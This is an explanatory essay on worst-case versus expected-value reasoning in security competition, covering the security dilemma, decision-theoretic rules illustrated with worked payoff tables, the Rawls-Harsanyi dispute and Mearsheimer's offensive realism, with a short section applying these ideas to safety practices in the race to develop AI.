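# Whether to assume the worst about a rival in security competition

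## What is unknown about a rival, and why it matters

In security competition, states or other organisations that can harm one another each try to become safer by growing stronger. A government can count much of what a rival owns, but it cannot observe what the rival's leaders want, and it knows even less about what their successors will want. Scholars of international relations disagree about how a state should act under this uncertainty. Some argue that it must assume the worst, because misplaced trust could be fatal. Others argue that it should weigh how likely each possibility is and consider the hostility that its own precautions provoke. The same disagreement now arises over artificial intelligence (AI), where governments and companies are also unsure how carefully their rivals are building a technology that could do great damage by accident.

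Britain faced this problem before the First World War, when Germany began to build a powerful navy. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) recounts that the British saw the new fleet as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis considers this half right, because Germany did mean its navy as an instrument against Britain. But Britain's navy, which it needed to keep its shipping lanes open, could also raid coasts and cut off trade, and the Germans knew that their colonies and merchant ships would be at Britain's mercy in any quarrel. It would have been hard for the British to tell from the fleet itself whether Germany had built it out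 of ambition or fear.

### Capabilities, intentions and motives

In this field, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. It does not imply disorder. A government that distrusts a rival has no police to call, so it must rely on its own forces and whatever help its allies choose to send.

A rival's capabilities are what it can do with its weapons, wealth and territory. Its intentions are what it plans to do, now or later, and its motives are the goals behind those plans. A state can learn about capabilities from spies and satellites. Intentions are harder to learn, partly because governments hide them and partly because they change. Jervis notes that leaders who are sincerely content today cannot bind themselves or their successors.

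A rival can also have offensive intentions but defensive motives. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. On one reading of the evidence, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had an offensive plan to use missiles in Cuba to put pressure on the American position in West Berlin. Yet much of his concern with Berlin was defensive, because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and shore up the East German regime. An observer who knew only the plan would have called Khrushchev an aggressor, but might have looked for a bargain after learning the goals behind it.

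A security-seeking state wants only to keep what it has, though fear may lead it to arm or attack. In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), the political scientist Charles Glaser calls a state greedy if it wants to expand even when it is secure. The difference matters for policy. Glaser writes in *Fear Factor* (2024) that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it with military strength and clear resolve, but that an insecure state is a harder problem because the same measures may frighten it further.

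States that seek only security sometimes attack others. In 1799 the Directory, the government of revolutionary France, went on the offensive against its neighbours. On Jervis's account, its leaders sought no new conquests and hoped only to break up the coalition against them and keep what the Revolution had already won. Real states also do not divide cleanly into security seekers and aggressors. Jervis later observed that few are wholly satisfied and that almost all would take a little more if it required almost no sacrifice. He identifies the aggressor by its willingness to make strenuous and dangerous efforts to expand.

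### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz (1950) argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* that when groups, such as states, live side by side with no higher authority over them, each fears attack and acquires power to guard against it. That power makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst", so they arm too. Because no group can ever feel entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power. Herz called this the security dilemma.

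The historian Herbert Butterfield (1950) reached a similar idea by studying past wars in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*. He thought that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's crimes, while historians writing long afterwards often find that each side was half in the right. One side was perhaps too wilful and the other too proud, and an underlying predicament had brought them into conflict.

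According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Herz and Butterfield disagreed about the source of the security dilemma. Herz stressed the structure in which groups find themselves, where they must kill or perish. Butterfield emphasized a failure of imagination, because people who know their own purposes are peaceful cannot grasp that others find them frightening. Butterfield also saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming this "Hobbesian fear", but Herz disagreed, according to Wheeler's *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008).

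A 1949 US Senate hearing shows the failure Butterfield had in mind. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that the new North Atlantic Treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the Biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis quotes the exchange as an example of circular reasoning. Officials who assume that a rival knows they are peaceful will take its alarm as proof of guilt. They will also see expense as the only drawback of more weapons, and so buy too many.

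Jervis singled out two conditions that govern how severe the dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to take territory or destroy forces compared with protecting them. Jervis breaks this into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces able to attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. If defence costs less than offence, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the arms race tapers off. If striking first is better, even a contented state has a reason to attack in a crisis.

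The other condition is whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. If they can, a state that wants only protection can buy mainly defensive forces, and its rivals can see that it has done so. Under the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as strength "insufficient for attack and adequate for defense".

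Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: contented states behave like aggressors, and crises tend to become wars | The dilemma persists in a milder form, and states can often find compatible policies |
| **Offensive and defensive forces can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; an aggressor's weapons give warning | Doubly stable: contented states have no reason to buy offensive forces |

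Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the world in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike. Europe before 1914 resembled the most dangerous world, largely because its leaders misjudged the technology. They expected whoever moved first to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. Governments' beliefs about whether offence or defence has the advantage can therefore matter as much as which one actually has it.

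Many strategists doubt that anyone can separate offensive from defensive forces in practice. They reason, as Booth and Wheeler explain, that a shield looks harmless until its owner also carries a sword. The administration of George W. Bush presented missile defence as protection against limited attacks by states such as Iran and North Korea. Critics replied that the United States could first fire its own nuclear missiles to disarm an enemy, then use its defences to stop the few enemy missiles that survived. The objection is strong where weapons work in combination, but some real differences between weapons remain. Jervis pointed out that in the 1970s a land-based missile could destroy either a city or another missile in its silo, so each side had to watch how many the other had. Missiles on submarines were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were of little use against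 other submarines, so each side could add more without endangering the other's.

### Interpreting a rival, then responding to it

Booth and Wheeler divide the decision into two steps. A government first has to interpret whether a rival's military preparations are meant for protection or for changing the existing order to the rival's advantage. It then has to respond, either by signalling that it will answer in kind or by offering reassurance. In the mid-1930s, British ministers were unsure what the new Nazi government in Germany wanted. Confronting German rearmament might inflame nationalist resentment of the Treaty of Versailles, but accepting it might let Germany get ahead in an arms race. A government that wrongly suspects its rival can create hostility that neither side intended, while one that trusts a hostile rival is open to coercion.

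A rival's motives are hard to infer because, as Jervis notes, the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. If conduct alone revealed motive, governments would know when they were in a security dilemma and would try to cope with it. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether the First World War was an example of a security dilemma.

A government that cannot settle the question can reason in two ways. Worst-case reasoning means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. In the blunt words of the political scientist Barry Posen, quoted by Booth and Wheeler, states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Expected-value reasoning means averaging each option's possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood, and choosing the option with the best average.

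A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints in part, shows how worst-case and expected-value reasoning can differ. Britain and Russia were both considering railways towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both built, the officer W. G. Nicholson wrote, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. Nicholson therefore recommended building, and comparing the worst outcome of each choice leads to the same advice. But he never mentioned that neither side might build, and Jervis says this omission strongly biased the analysis. Someone reasoning by expected value would have had to ask how likely Russia was not to build, and whether a British line would make that less likely.

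Offensive and defensive realists divide along similar lines. Offensive realism, chiefly the political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory, holds that uncertainty under anarchy drives great powers to seek as much power as they can. In this view, a state is safest when it dominates its region, so it looks for chances to gain at its rivals' expense and takes them when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Defensive realism, of which Kenneth Waltz and Glaser offer different versions, holds that restraint and cooperation are often a state's safest course under anarchy. Beyond a certain point, more power adds little safety and gives other states a reason to resist. In *Mearsheimer's World*, a review of Mearsheimer's main book, Glenn Snyder (2002) found it somewhat puzzling that Mearsheimer and Waltz reached such different conclusions from such similar assumptions. He explained that they differ over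 how much security states want.

### How carefully a rival builds

A rival's motives are one unknown. Another, when competitors are developing a technology whose accidents could harm everyone, is how careful each of them is. A badly built AI system may do damage far from the people who made it, whereas a badly built German battleship would have endangered its own crew and, if anything, reassured the British. Carelessness is also separate from hostility, since a developer with no hostile aims may still test too little or release too early, and an ambitious one may be careful.

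Safety practices are what an AI developer does to prevent harm from its systems, including testing, safeguards, security and willingness to delay. An AI race is a competition to reach more powerful AI first, in which a developer can move faster by taking less care.

As of December 2026, the main competitors in AI are states, chiefly the United States and China, and a small number of companies. The American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest models open to the public. Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download and run, which are some months behind. The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released, so outsiders cannot tell from a rival's products how advanced it is. AI already writes most of these companies' code and does a growing share of their research, but the methods for keeping such systems under control are still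 imperfect. One developer's carelessness matters to the others for two reasons. First, if it lost control of a system that can break into other computers, or let thieves copy one, the harm would reach its competitors and other people who had never dealt with it. Second, a developer that skips a month of testing gains a month on its competitors, which gives them a reason to skip testing too.

Companies, unlike states, have courts and regulators above them. A court can enforce a contract between two American developers, and a legislature can require both to disclose how they test their systems and can fine either one for refusing. Anarchy in the strict sense, meaning the absence of a higher authority, therefore describes the relation between Washington and Beijing much better than the relation between two firms in San Francisco. Competition law can also get in the way, because it restricts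 what rival firms may agree among themselves, and that could include an agreement to slow down. An American and a Chinese developer have less legal protection against each other, because each answers first to its own government and no authority above both governments can enforce a safety agreement.

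## Choosing a rule for deciding under uncertainty

A government that cannot tell whether a rival is hostile must still decide whether to arm against it. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, and two governments that agree on every fact may act differently because they follow different rules. An invented example illustrates the differences. The government can arm or show restraint, and the rival is either hostile or not. The numbers represent losses of lives, territory and money in arbitrary units, so lower is better.

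| | Rival is hostile | Rival is not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 100 | 0 |
| **Arming** | 30 | 20 |

A hostile rival exploits restraint and inflicts a loss of 100. Arming reduces that loss to 30, including the price of the weapons. If the rival is not hostile, restraint causes no loss and arming wastes 20.

### Worst case, expected value and regret

A government that assumes the worst compares only the largest loss in each row. Restraint could lead to a loss of 100 and arming to a loss of at most 30, so the government arms. Economists call this rule maximin because it maximises the minimum payoff. The likelihood of hostility does not affect the choice, as long as hostility is possible.

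Expected-value reasoning requires a probability *p* that the rival is hostile. Restraint has an expected loss of 100*p*, and arming has an expected loss of 30*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 10*p*. The two are equal when 90*p* = 20, so the break-even probability is about 0.22. A government that puts the chance of hostility at 0.10 expects a loss of 10 from restraint and 21 from arming, so it chooses restraint. At 0.40, the expected losses are 40 and 24, so it arms.

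A third rule, minimax regret, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this rule, the government picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have, given the rival's true intentions. Restraint has a regret of 70 if the rival is hostile, and arming has a regret of 20 if the rival is peaceful, so the government arms.

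All three rules therefore favour arming whenever the chance of hostility is above 0.22. Even someone who averages outcomes and thinks the rival is three times as likely to be peaceful as hostile will arm. In this example, worst-case and expected-value reasoning conflict only over rivals that are very probably peaceful, and smaller losses from arming would narrow the disagreement further. If arming led to a loss of 12 against a hostile rival and 2 against a peaceful one, the break-even probability would fall to 2/90, or about 0.02.

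Minimax regret is awkward too, because adding an option that nobody would choose can change how it ranks the others. Suppose the government could also offer the rival a close partnership, which would bring a gain of 60 if the rival is peaceful and a loss of 200 if it is hostile. Arming against a peaceful rival now means missing the gain from partnership, so the largest regret from arming rises from 20 to 80. The largest regret from restraint is still 70, and from partnership it is 170. The rule now favours restraint, although the costs of restraint and arming have not changed.

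### When arming can start a war

The table leaves out one of the main dangers of arming. A rival that wanted only security might take fright at the new weapons and attack before they were ready. If such a war would cost 120, the table needs another column:

| | Rival is hostile | Rival is not hostile and stays calm | Rival is not hostile but would attack out of fear if the government arms |
|---|---|---|---|
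| **Restraint** | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Arming** | 30 | 20 | 120 |

The worst outcome of arming is now 120, and the worst outcome of restraint is still 100. A government that reasons from the worst case therefore switches to restraint. A government that uses minimax regret also switches to restraint, because the largest regret from arming rises to 120. Neither result depends on how likely the war is, so even a one-in-a-million chance would be enough.

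Under expected value, the new danger is weighted by its probability. If *q* is the probability that arming would set off the war, the government should arm when *p* exceeds (20 + 100*q*)/90. A *q* of 0.01 raises the threshold only from 0.22 to 0.23, but a *q* of 0.10 raises it to 0.33, which could well change the decision. Defensive realists such as Glaser give this kind of danger considerable weight because they expect arming to change how the rival behaves.

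An advocate of arming could restore the original advice by adding a disaster on the other side, such as restraint tempting a hostile rival into a larger war with a loss of 150. Someone else could then describe a still worse war that began with arming. People using worst-case reasoning can end this exchange only by deciding which disasters are realistic enough to list, which already requires judging how likely they are. "Assume the worst" sounds like advice to arm only if the speaker has counted the dangers of restraint and left out the dangers of arming.

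### When the probabilities are unknown

A defender of worst-case reasoning may answer that nobody knows *p* or *q*. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people often confuse risk with uncertainty. Under risk, they can measure the chance of each outcome, as at a roulette table, while under uncertainty they know what might happen but cannot put a probability on it. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) pairs Knight's distinction with a similar one by John Maynard Keynes, who wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war.

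Leaders often cannot assign reliable probabilities to what a rival will do. In *Radical uncertainty and pragmatism*, the political scientist Janice Gross Stein (2024) says that if leaders asked intelligence analysts for the probability that Xi Jinping would attack Taiwan in the next decade, the honest answer would be "I do not know". Estimating probabilities requires plentiful data from repeated, similar events, and such data are rare in international politics. Stein also describes a harder condition, radical uncertainty, in which leaders cannot even list the possible consequences of their actions. Mearsheimer and his co-author Sebastian Rosato reject the use of expected value in international politics partly because reliable probabilities are so scarce.

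Officials who do give probabilities may only be hiding their ignorance. Stein retells the discussion before the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad. The leader of the CIA team was 95% sure that bin Laden was inside. Most of the others said about 80%, and some said as low as 30 or 40%. President Barack Obama called it a coin flip, and later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Stein adds that the advisers failed to separate the likelihood that bin Laden was there from their confidence in their own estimates.

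A spread this wide does not always prevent a decision. If a raid had been worth ordering at any chance above 25%, every adviser's estimate would have supported it. Sunstein calls it bounded uncertainty when people can say only that a probability lies within some range, and he recommends checking whether the whole range falls on one side of the break-even point. In the original table, a government that puts the probability of hostility between 0.30 and 0.95 should arm, and one that puts it between 0.05 and 0.15 should not. The decision is hard when the range includes the break-even point of 0.22.

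The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a free choice between two bets. One pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election, and the other pays $100 if that candidate loses. Refusing both would be foolish, since either gives you a free chance of winning money. But if you bet on victory, you act as though the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half, and if you bet on defeat, you act as though it is at most one half. Similarly, a government that shows restraint in the original table acts as though the chance of hostility is 0.22 or less, even if nobody has estimated it.

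Sunstein accepts that choices imply probabilities but denies that this makes the probabilities worth acting on. His two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, and an observer could infer probabilities from those choices, but nobody would conclude that the dogs know the odds. Sunstein seems right about this. Harsanyi's argument does not give a government knowledge it lacks, but it does show that a government cannot escape responsibility for an estimate by refusing to make one, because whether its decision is good depends on how likely hostility was.

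Another way to cope with ignorance is to treat every possibility as equally likely. With two columns in the table, hostility gets a probability of one half, and arming is clearly better, with an expected loss of 25 against 50 for restraint. With three columns, each gets one third, and restraint is better, with an expected loss of about 33 against 57 for arming. The choice changes only because the possibilities are divided more finely, which supports Sunstein's view that the principle is essentially arbitrary.

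### Between the worst case and the average

Some rules let a government use what it knows about probabilities without having to settle on a single number. One such rule, from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), grew out of a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. A player wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn at random. People often have no preference between the colours, yet they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B whichever colour they have to name.

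No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers urn A when betting on black seems to think that fewer than half the balls in urn B are black. But the same person also prefers urn A when betting on red, which would mean that fewer than half are red. These cannot both be true, since every ball is black or red. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the preference by supposing that people consider a range of probabilities for urn B and judge each bet by the least favourable one. If the probability of black could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, so could the probability of red, and people would value a bet on either colour from urn B at $40, compared with $50 for a bet on urn A.

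They also proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions will choose as if by this rule. One condition is that the person likes to hedge. A player who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name has an even chance of winning from urn B, whatever its contents, and so may prefer the coin toss to a bet on either colour. Ordinary expected-value reasoning gives no reason for that preference.

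In the original table, a government using the rule would compare the highest expected cost of each option across its range of estimates. If it puts the probability of hostility between 0.05 and 0.30, the highest expected cost is 30 for restraint and 23 for arming, so it arms. If the range is 0.05 to 0.15, the figures are 15 and 21.5, so it does not arm. Both costs rise with the probability of hostility, so only the upper end of the range matters, and the government arms if that is above 0.22. If it cannot narrow the range from 0 to 1, the rule gives the same answer as maximin.

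Because arming could frighten the rival into war, the rule is pessimistic about that risk as well as about the rival's hostility. Suppose the probability of hostility is between 0.05 and 0.30, and the probability that arming sets off a war is between 0 and 0.10. The highest expected loss from restraint is still 30, but the highest from arming is now 33, reached when both probabilities are at their upper limits, so the government holds back. This is a better way to be cautious than plain maximin because it takes account of how likely a war is. If the probability of war were at most 0.01, it would add only 1 to the expected loss from arming, and the government would arm, as it would with no risk of war. The rule's weakness is that officials can stretch the ranges to get the decision they want, raising the upper limit for hostility if they favor arming or the one for war if they oppose it.

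*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates the pessimism of people who do not know the probabilities from the extra attention that some people give to bad outcomes even when they do. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) defends a rule of the second kind, which gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would but still gives some weight to better ones. In one version, a cautious person squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so that an 85% chance counts as about 72%.

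If a government treated the chance that its rival is peaceful in this way, the break-even probability of hostility in the original table would fall from 0.22 to about 0.12. The government would arm against some rivals that an expected-value reasoner would leave alone, but not against every rival that might be hostile. Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ over how much extra weight to give worse outcomes, and the differences show most when a choice is made only once and some outcomes are far worse than others, as is often the case in decisions about rivals. Two ministers could agree on every probability and cost in the table and still disagree about arming, without either being mistaken.

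In *Uncertainty and Deterrence* (2016), Yakov Ben-Haim, a professor of mechanical engineering, stops seeking the best expected result. He objects that theories of deterrence treat ignorance too neatly. In one such theory, each side's beliefs about the other are spread evenly between zero and one. He doubts that this could capture what the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser was unsure about in the mid-1960s, such as how Israel would react if Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran.

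Ben-Haim's alternative is robust satisficing. To satisfice is to meet a requirement without trying to do better. The planner first decides what result would be tolerable, and then picks the option that achieves it over the widest range of errors in the planner's expectations. Ben-Haim designed the method to work without probabilities, but the uncertain estimate can itself be a probability, such as *p* in the original table. Suppose the government's best guess is that hostility has a probability of 0.10, and it can tolerate an expected cost of no more than 25. Restraint stays within that limit until *p* reaches 0.25, and arming does so until *p* reaches 0.50. The government therefore arms, because arming leaves more room for error, even though by its own best guess restraint would cost less than half as much.

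The answer depends on the limit, however. If the government can tolerate an expected cost of only 15, arming is ruled out because it always costs at least 20, and the government has to choose restraint and hope that its guess is not far off. The advice changes at a limit of about 22. A planner who sets the limit just above or below that has in effect made the decision, so the reasons for the limit need as much scrutiny as the estimate. Robustness measured from a poor best guess may also offer little protection, and the government uses this method because it knows little about the rival.

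### Rawls and Harsanyi on maximin

The best-known dispute over maximin is about social justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He argued that they would protect basic liberties and then allow inequalities only where these help the worst-off. He compared this to choosing by maximin, because it is how someone would design a society if an enemy were going to assign their place in it.

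Rawls wrote that maximin is clearly not a suitable guide in general, but that it becomes plausible when all three of these conditions hold. The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, cares very little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and has other options that could lead to outcomes the chooser could hardly accept.

Harsanyi answered with an everyday example. Someone in New York has a dull, badly paid job on offer there and an excellent one in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job means catching a plane. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job in New York and death in a crash on the way to Chicago, so it favours New York however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi's basic objection is that it is irrational to let behaviour depend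 wholly on a possible misfortune, no matter how unlikely it is.

He added that following maximin amounts to treating the worst possibility as certain or nearly so. In the original table, anyone who puts the probability of hostility above 0.22 would also arm, so that decision alone does not show this. But if restraint against a hostile rival cost 31 instead of 100, maximin would still favour arming, which costs 30. Arming would then save 1 if the rival were hostile and waste 20 if it were not. A government maximising expected value would arm only if it were more than 95% sure the rival was hostile.

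Rawls himself gave a version of this difficulty. Suppose one option yields either nothing or *n*, and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. Maximin always favours the second, because its worst outcome, 1/*n*, is better than nothing. When *n* is a million, that means giving up a chance of a million to make sure of a millionth. Rawls accepted that this would be irrational but replied that such extreme trade-offs do not arise when people choose the basic institutions of a society. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also insisted that the principle of justice and the rule for uncertainty are very different, and said that maximin was meant for large questions and not for how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi found this defence inept, because a country that has to divide scarce medical care between those who would benefit most and those who are most hopelessly ill faces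 the doctor's problem on a larger scale.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi started from different moral ideals, and that it is a mistake to see their disagreement as a technical one about decision theory. A government deciding whether to arm can set aside the moral question of what a society owes its poorest members. On the narrower question of when to use maximin, the two were closer than their tone suggests. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where expected value would lead to much the same ones, and Rawls defended it only under special conditions.

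Those conditions fit the original table fairly well if the government has no idea how likely hostility is, could hardly bear a loss of 100 and would not much miss the 20 it might waste on weapons. They do not fit once arming can start a war, because no option then guarantees a tolerable result. Restraint risks a loss of 100, and arming risks a loss of 120. Rawls also illustrated maximin with a case in which the circumstances do not depend on what the chooser does, whereas a rival's behaviour may depend on what the government does.

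A state that knows its opponent wants to do it the greatest possible harm has good reason to judge each option by its worst outcome, as maximin does, because the opponent will try to bring that outcome about. But Rawls said that people choosing principles of justice should not assume that an enemy will decide their place in society, because that assumption would be false. A state in security competition does not know whether its rival is such an enemy. If it adopts maximin because the rival might be one, it acts as if it had already settled that question.

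### Using maximin against catastrophe

Rawls's conditions also appear in arguments about environmental and technological disasters. Sunstein reports that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used them in 2006 to defend a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof that it will come. Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. One leads to either a $100 gift or being shot, and the other leads to either a $50 gift or a slap on the wrist. With no information about the chances, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for another $50.

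Gardiner adds a fourth requirement to Rawls's three, that the disaster must be realistic. This answers the objection that anybody can invent a catastrophe to fit any policy, but it also brings probability back in, as Sunstein notices, because dismissing a threat as unrealistic means saying that its probability is trivial. Gardiner thinks that climate change meets all four requirements, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. *There is no core to precaution (2009)* objects that no single principle captures what sensible precaution involves, and points to the variety of practices that people use in navigation.

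Sunstein's main doubt concerns the condition that the chooser should care little about what maximin gives up. If a government could remove an unknown chance of catastrophe for a dollar, the choice would be obvious without a theory. Real precautions are expensive and may bring dangers of their own. Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what the government would lose by guarding against it. A government can often answer both questions roughly even when it knows nothing about the probabilities. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither option offers far greater gains, and the precaution does not cause very large losses.

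The original table passes this test if a waste of 20 is bearable, since a worst case of 100 is much worse than one of 30. The table with the war fails because its worst cases, 100 and 120, are close and the precaution could cause the larger loss.

Maximin can also exhaust a budget when there are many threats. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or even 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser hazards whose probabilities it knows, some as high as 90%. Removing any one of them is expensive. Under maximin, the society would spend heavily on the potential catastrophes first, and after removing even one it might have no money left to prevent serious harm that was almost certain to occur. A state that armed against the worst each of its neighbours might do could run out of money in the same way.

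In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive in four kinds of case. In two of them, the worst outcomes are fairly likely or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify removing them. This supports Harsanyi's claim that maximin tends to be sensible where expected value agrees with it. In the third, very bad outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones, and the fourth involves uncertainty in Knight's sense.

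In the later article, Sunstein ends by accepting strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even at the risk of taking too many precautions. That risk is easier to accept with floods than with rivals, because building a sea wall too high wastes concrete but doesn't make flooding more likely, while a rival may respond to precautions by becoming more threatening.

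### When survival has infinite weight

Someone may still object to this weighing when a country's survival is at stake, since no saving could make up for its destruction. One way to express this objection is to give destruction an infinite cost. If the 100 in the original table becomes infinite, restraint has an infinite expected cost whenever *p* is above zero, while arming costs at most 30. The government should then arm even if the chance of hostility is one in a billion.

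But arming may also have some chance of ending in destruction. If the war in the second table could destroy the country, arming has an infinite expected loss too. Between nuclear powers, a false alarm or a misjudged crisis could lead to ruin under almost any policy, so ruling out every option with some chance of extinction would rule out almost all of them. Expected loss then can't be used to choose among these policies. A policy with a 50% chance of destroying the country ranks no worse than one with a one-in-a-billion chance, because half of infinity and a billionth of infinity are both infinite.

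A government could avoid this by first choosing whatever makes destruction least likely and considering other losses only to break ties. That would separate the 50% chance from the tiny one, but it would also require the government to give up any amount of wealth or freedom to lower the chance of destruction by one part in a trillion. Harsanyi objected to this kind of conclusion in maximin, where a minute probability overrides everything else.

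Treating destruction as a very large but finite loss works better. Suppose the loss is 10,000, and that destruction would follow either from restraint towards a hostile rival or from arming against a frightened one. The government should then arm if the probability of hostility exceeds the probability of war with a frightened rival by more than about 0.002. Because the possible loss is so large, the price of the weapons hardly affects the decision, which depends almost entirely on which danger is more likely.

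## The argument that states must assume the worst

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the main statement of offensive realism, Mearsheimer argues that great powers have to treat one another as potential attackers, and that a government cannot safely rely on its own estimate of whether a rival is hostile. He thinks great powers would still compete for power, and might go to war, even if all of them were content with what they had, which is why he calls the situation a tragedy.

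### From five assumptions to a struggle for power

The theory rests on five assumptions:

1. The international system is anarchic.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack the others.
3. No state can be certain of another state's intentions.
4. Survival is the primary goal of great powers.
5. Great powers are rational. They understand their surroundings, consider how others will respond, and think about the long term as well as the present.

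None of these describes any state as aggressive, as Mearsheimer insisted when Ken Booth, Nicholas Wheeler and Michael Williams interviewed him for *Conversations in International Relations* (2006). The great powers might all be satisfied or all be bent on conquest, and the theory starts from the fact that nobody can tell which.

Mearsheimer argues that these assumptions together lead first to fear. Any great power could attack and might want to, and no authority could stop it. A frightened state therefore has to protect itself. It may find allies, but in *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) describes most alliances as temporary marriages of convenience. The best protection is to be so strong that nobody dares attack, so states look for chances to gain power at one another's expense. Taken to its conclusion, this means seeking hegemony, or dominance over all the other states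 in the system. Mearsheimer thinks oceans make it practically impossible to dominate the whole world, so a great power tries to dominate its own region and to stop any rival from dominating another.

The third assumption sets Mearsheimer apart from Waltz, who tried to explain security competition with only anarchy and the wish to survive. States that wanted only to survive, and knew this about each other, would have no reason to be afraid. In the second part of *Conversations in International Relations*, he borrows the political scientist Randall Schweller's remark that security would be meaningless in a world that had never experienced crime. For the theory to work, there must be some chance that a neighbour is an aggressor or will become one.

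But the third assumption establishes only "some chance", and states will struggle for power only if they act as though the chance were much larger. Mearsheimer writes in *Tragedy* that intentions are ultimately unknowable, and that states worried about survival therefore "must make worst-case assumptions about their rivals' intentions". He does not list this among his five assumptions because he regards it as following from them. When his interviewers said he was jumping from uncertainty to the conclusion that aggression is rational, he answered, "That is precisely what I argue."

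### Why a prudent state might assume the worst

The strongest reason to assume the worst is that wrongly trusting a neighbour can do far more harm than wrongly distrusting one. A state that is too suspicious wastes money and loses a friend, but one that is too trusting may be conquered and have no chance to learn from its mistake. It also cannot count on rescue because, as Mearsheimer says, nobody answers when a state dials 911.

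A state's intentions can also change faster than a rival can build an army. In 1945 the United States was allied with China against Japan and with the Soviet Union against Germany. Within about five years both allies were its enemies, and Japan and West Germany were becoming its friends. Mearsheimer concludes that even perfect knowledge of what a rival wants today would not be enough. If the rival turned aggressive ten years later, a neighbour that had passed up chances to grow stronger in the meantime might not have time to catch up. His co-author Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its conduct is a reliable guide to what it intends.

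Capabilities seem to be a more reliable basis for planning than intentions. A government can count a rival's tanks and warships, and if it is ready for everything those forces could do, it does not have to guess what they are for.

Yet counting great powers takes judgement too, as Mearsheimer's own work shows. In the October 2004 interview, he said that China, Russia and the United States were all great powers and that the world was not unipolar, meaning that it had more than one great power. By 2025 he was describing the whole period from 1991 to 2017 as unipolar, though he still defined a great power in almost the same way, as a state that has a nuclear deterrent and could put up a serious fight against the strongest state in an all-out conventional war.

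In Goddard, MacDonald and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2026), a set of replies to Mearsheimer's article, Rajesh Rajagopalan challenges the newer classification by asking what Russia gained around 2017 that could have made it a great power again. Its economy was about 11% the size of the American economy in 1991 and 7% in 2024, and it had thousands of long-range nuclear warheads throughout. Mearsheimer answers with a 2019 report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged Russia able to fight a major ground war against the West or China. If specialists can disagree over whether Russia is a great power, then capabilities are also uncertain, though less so than intentions. Future capabilities, which matter most to a state planning decades ahead, are even harder to know than present ones.

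### Possible and probable

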